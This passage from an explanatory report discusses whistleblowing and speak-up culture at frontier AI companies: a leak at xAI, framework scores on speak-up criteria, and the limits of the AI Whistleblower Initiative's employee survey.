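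The institute did find a leak at xAI. In July 2025, insiders anonymously gave Business Insider documents about a project in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to teach its chatbot to recognise emotions. Staff who go to the press may have lost faith in internal channels, like the workers who went to the NRC about Watts Bar. But one leak is weak evidence, and the public record doesn't show whether anyone had complained internally first.

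*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published plans for managing severe risks. One of its 65 criteria was speak-up culture. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most of the others scored 10% or less. Anthropic did well partly because it promised to allow anonymous reporting, protect against retaliation, and not impose non-disparagement agreements that could stop people from publicly raising safety concerns.

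These scores measure what companies wrote in one kind of document. xAI scored 75%, but the Future of Life Institute gave its whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10. The scores probably differ because xAI included a few promises about whistleblowers in its safety framework but published no separate policy. OpenAI, by contrast, published a detailed reporting policy but put little about it in its framework. Stelling and colleagues themselves warn that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does.

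The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI)'s survey with Coventry University comes closest to measuring whether staff stay silent about their concerns. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels they know about. To exclude outsiders, AIWI includes questions that only people inside these companies should be able to answer, and checks for inconsistent responses. AIWI does not appear to have published any results as of early December 2026.

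The survey results will be valuable but limited. People choose whether to take part, so those with a grievance may be overrepresented, and the most frightened may not respond. AIWI promises not to collect metadata but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and a cautious engineer might notice the contradiction. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so there may be too few answers to say much about any one lab, and AIWI does not plan to rank the companies.

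The survey also comes four years after Google dismissed Lemoine, and there is no earlier version to compare it with. It could show how many people now keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, but not whether that number rose in 2022. If AIWI repeats the same questions every year, researchers will have a baseline the next time an employee is publicly ridiculed.
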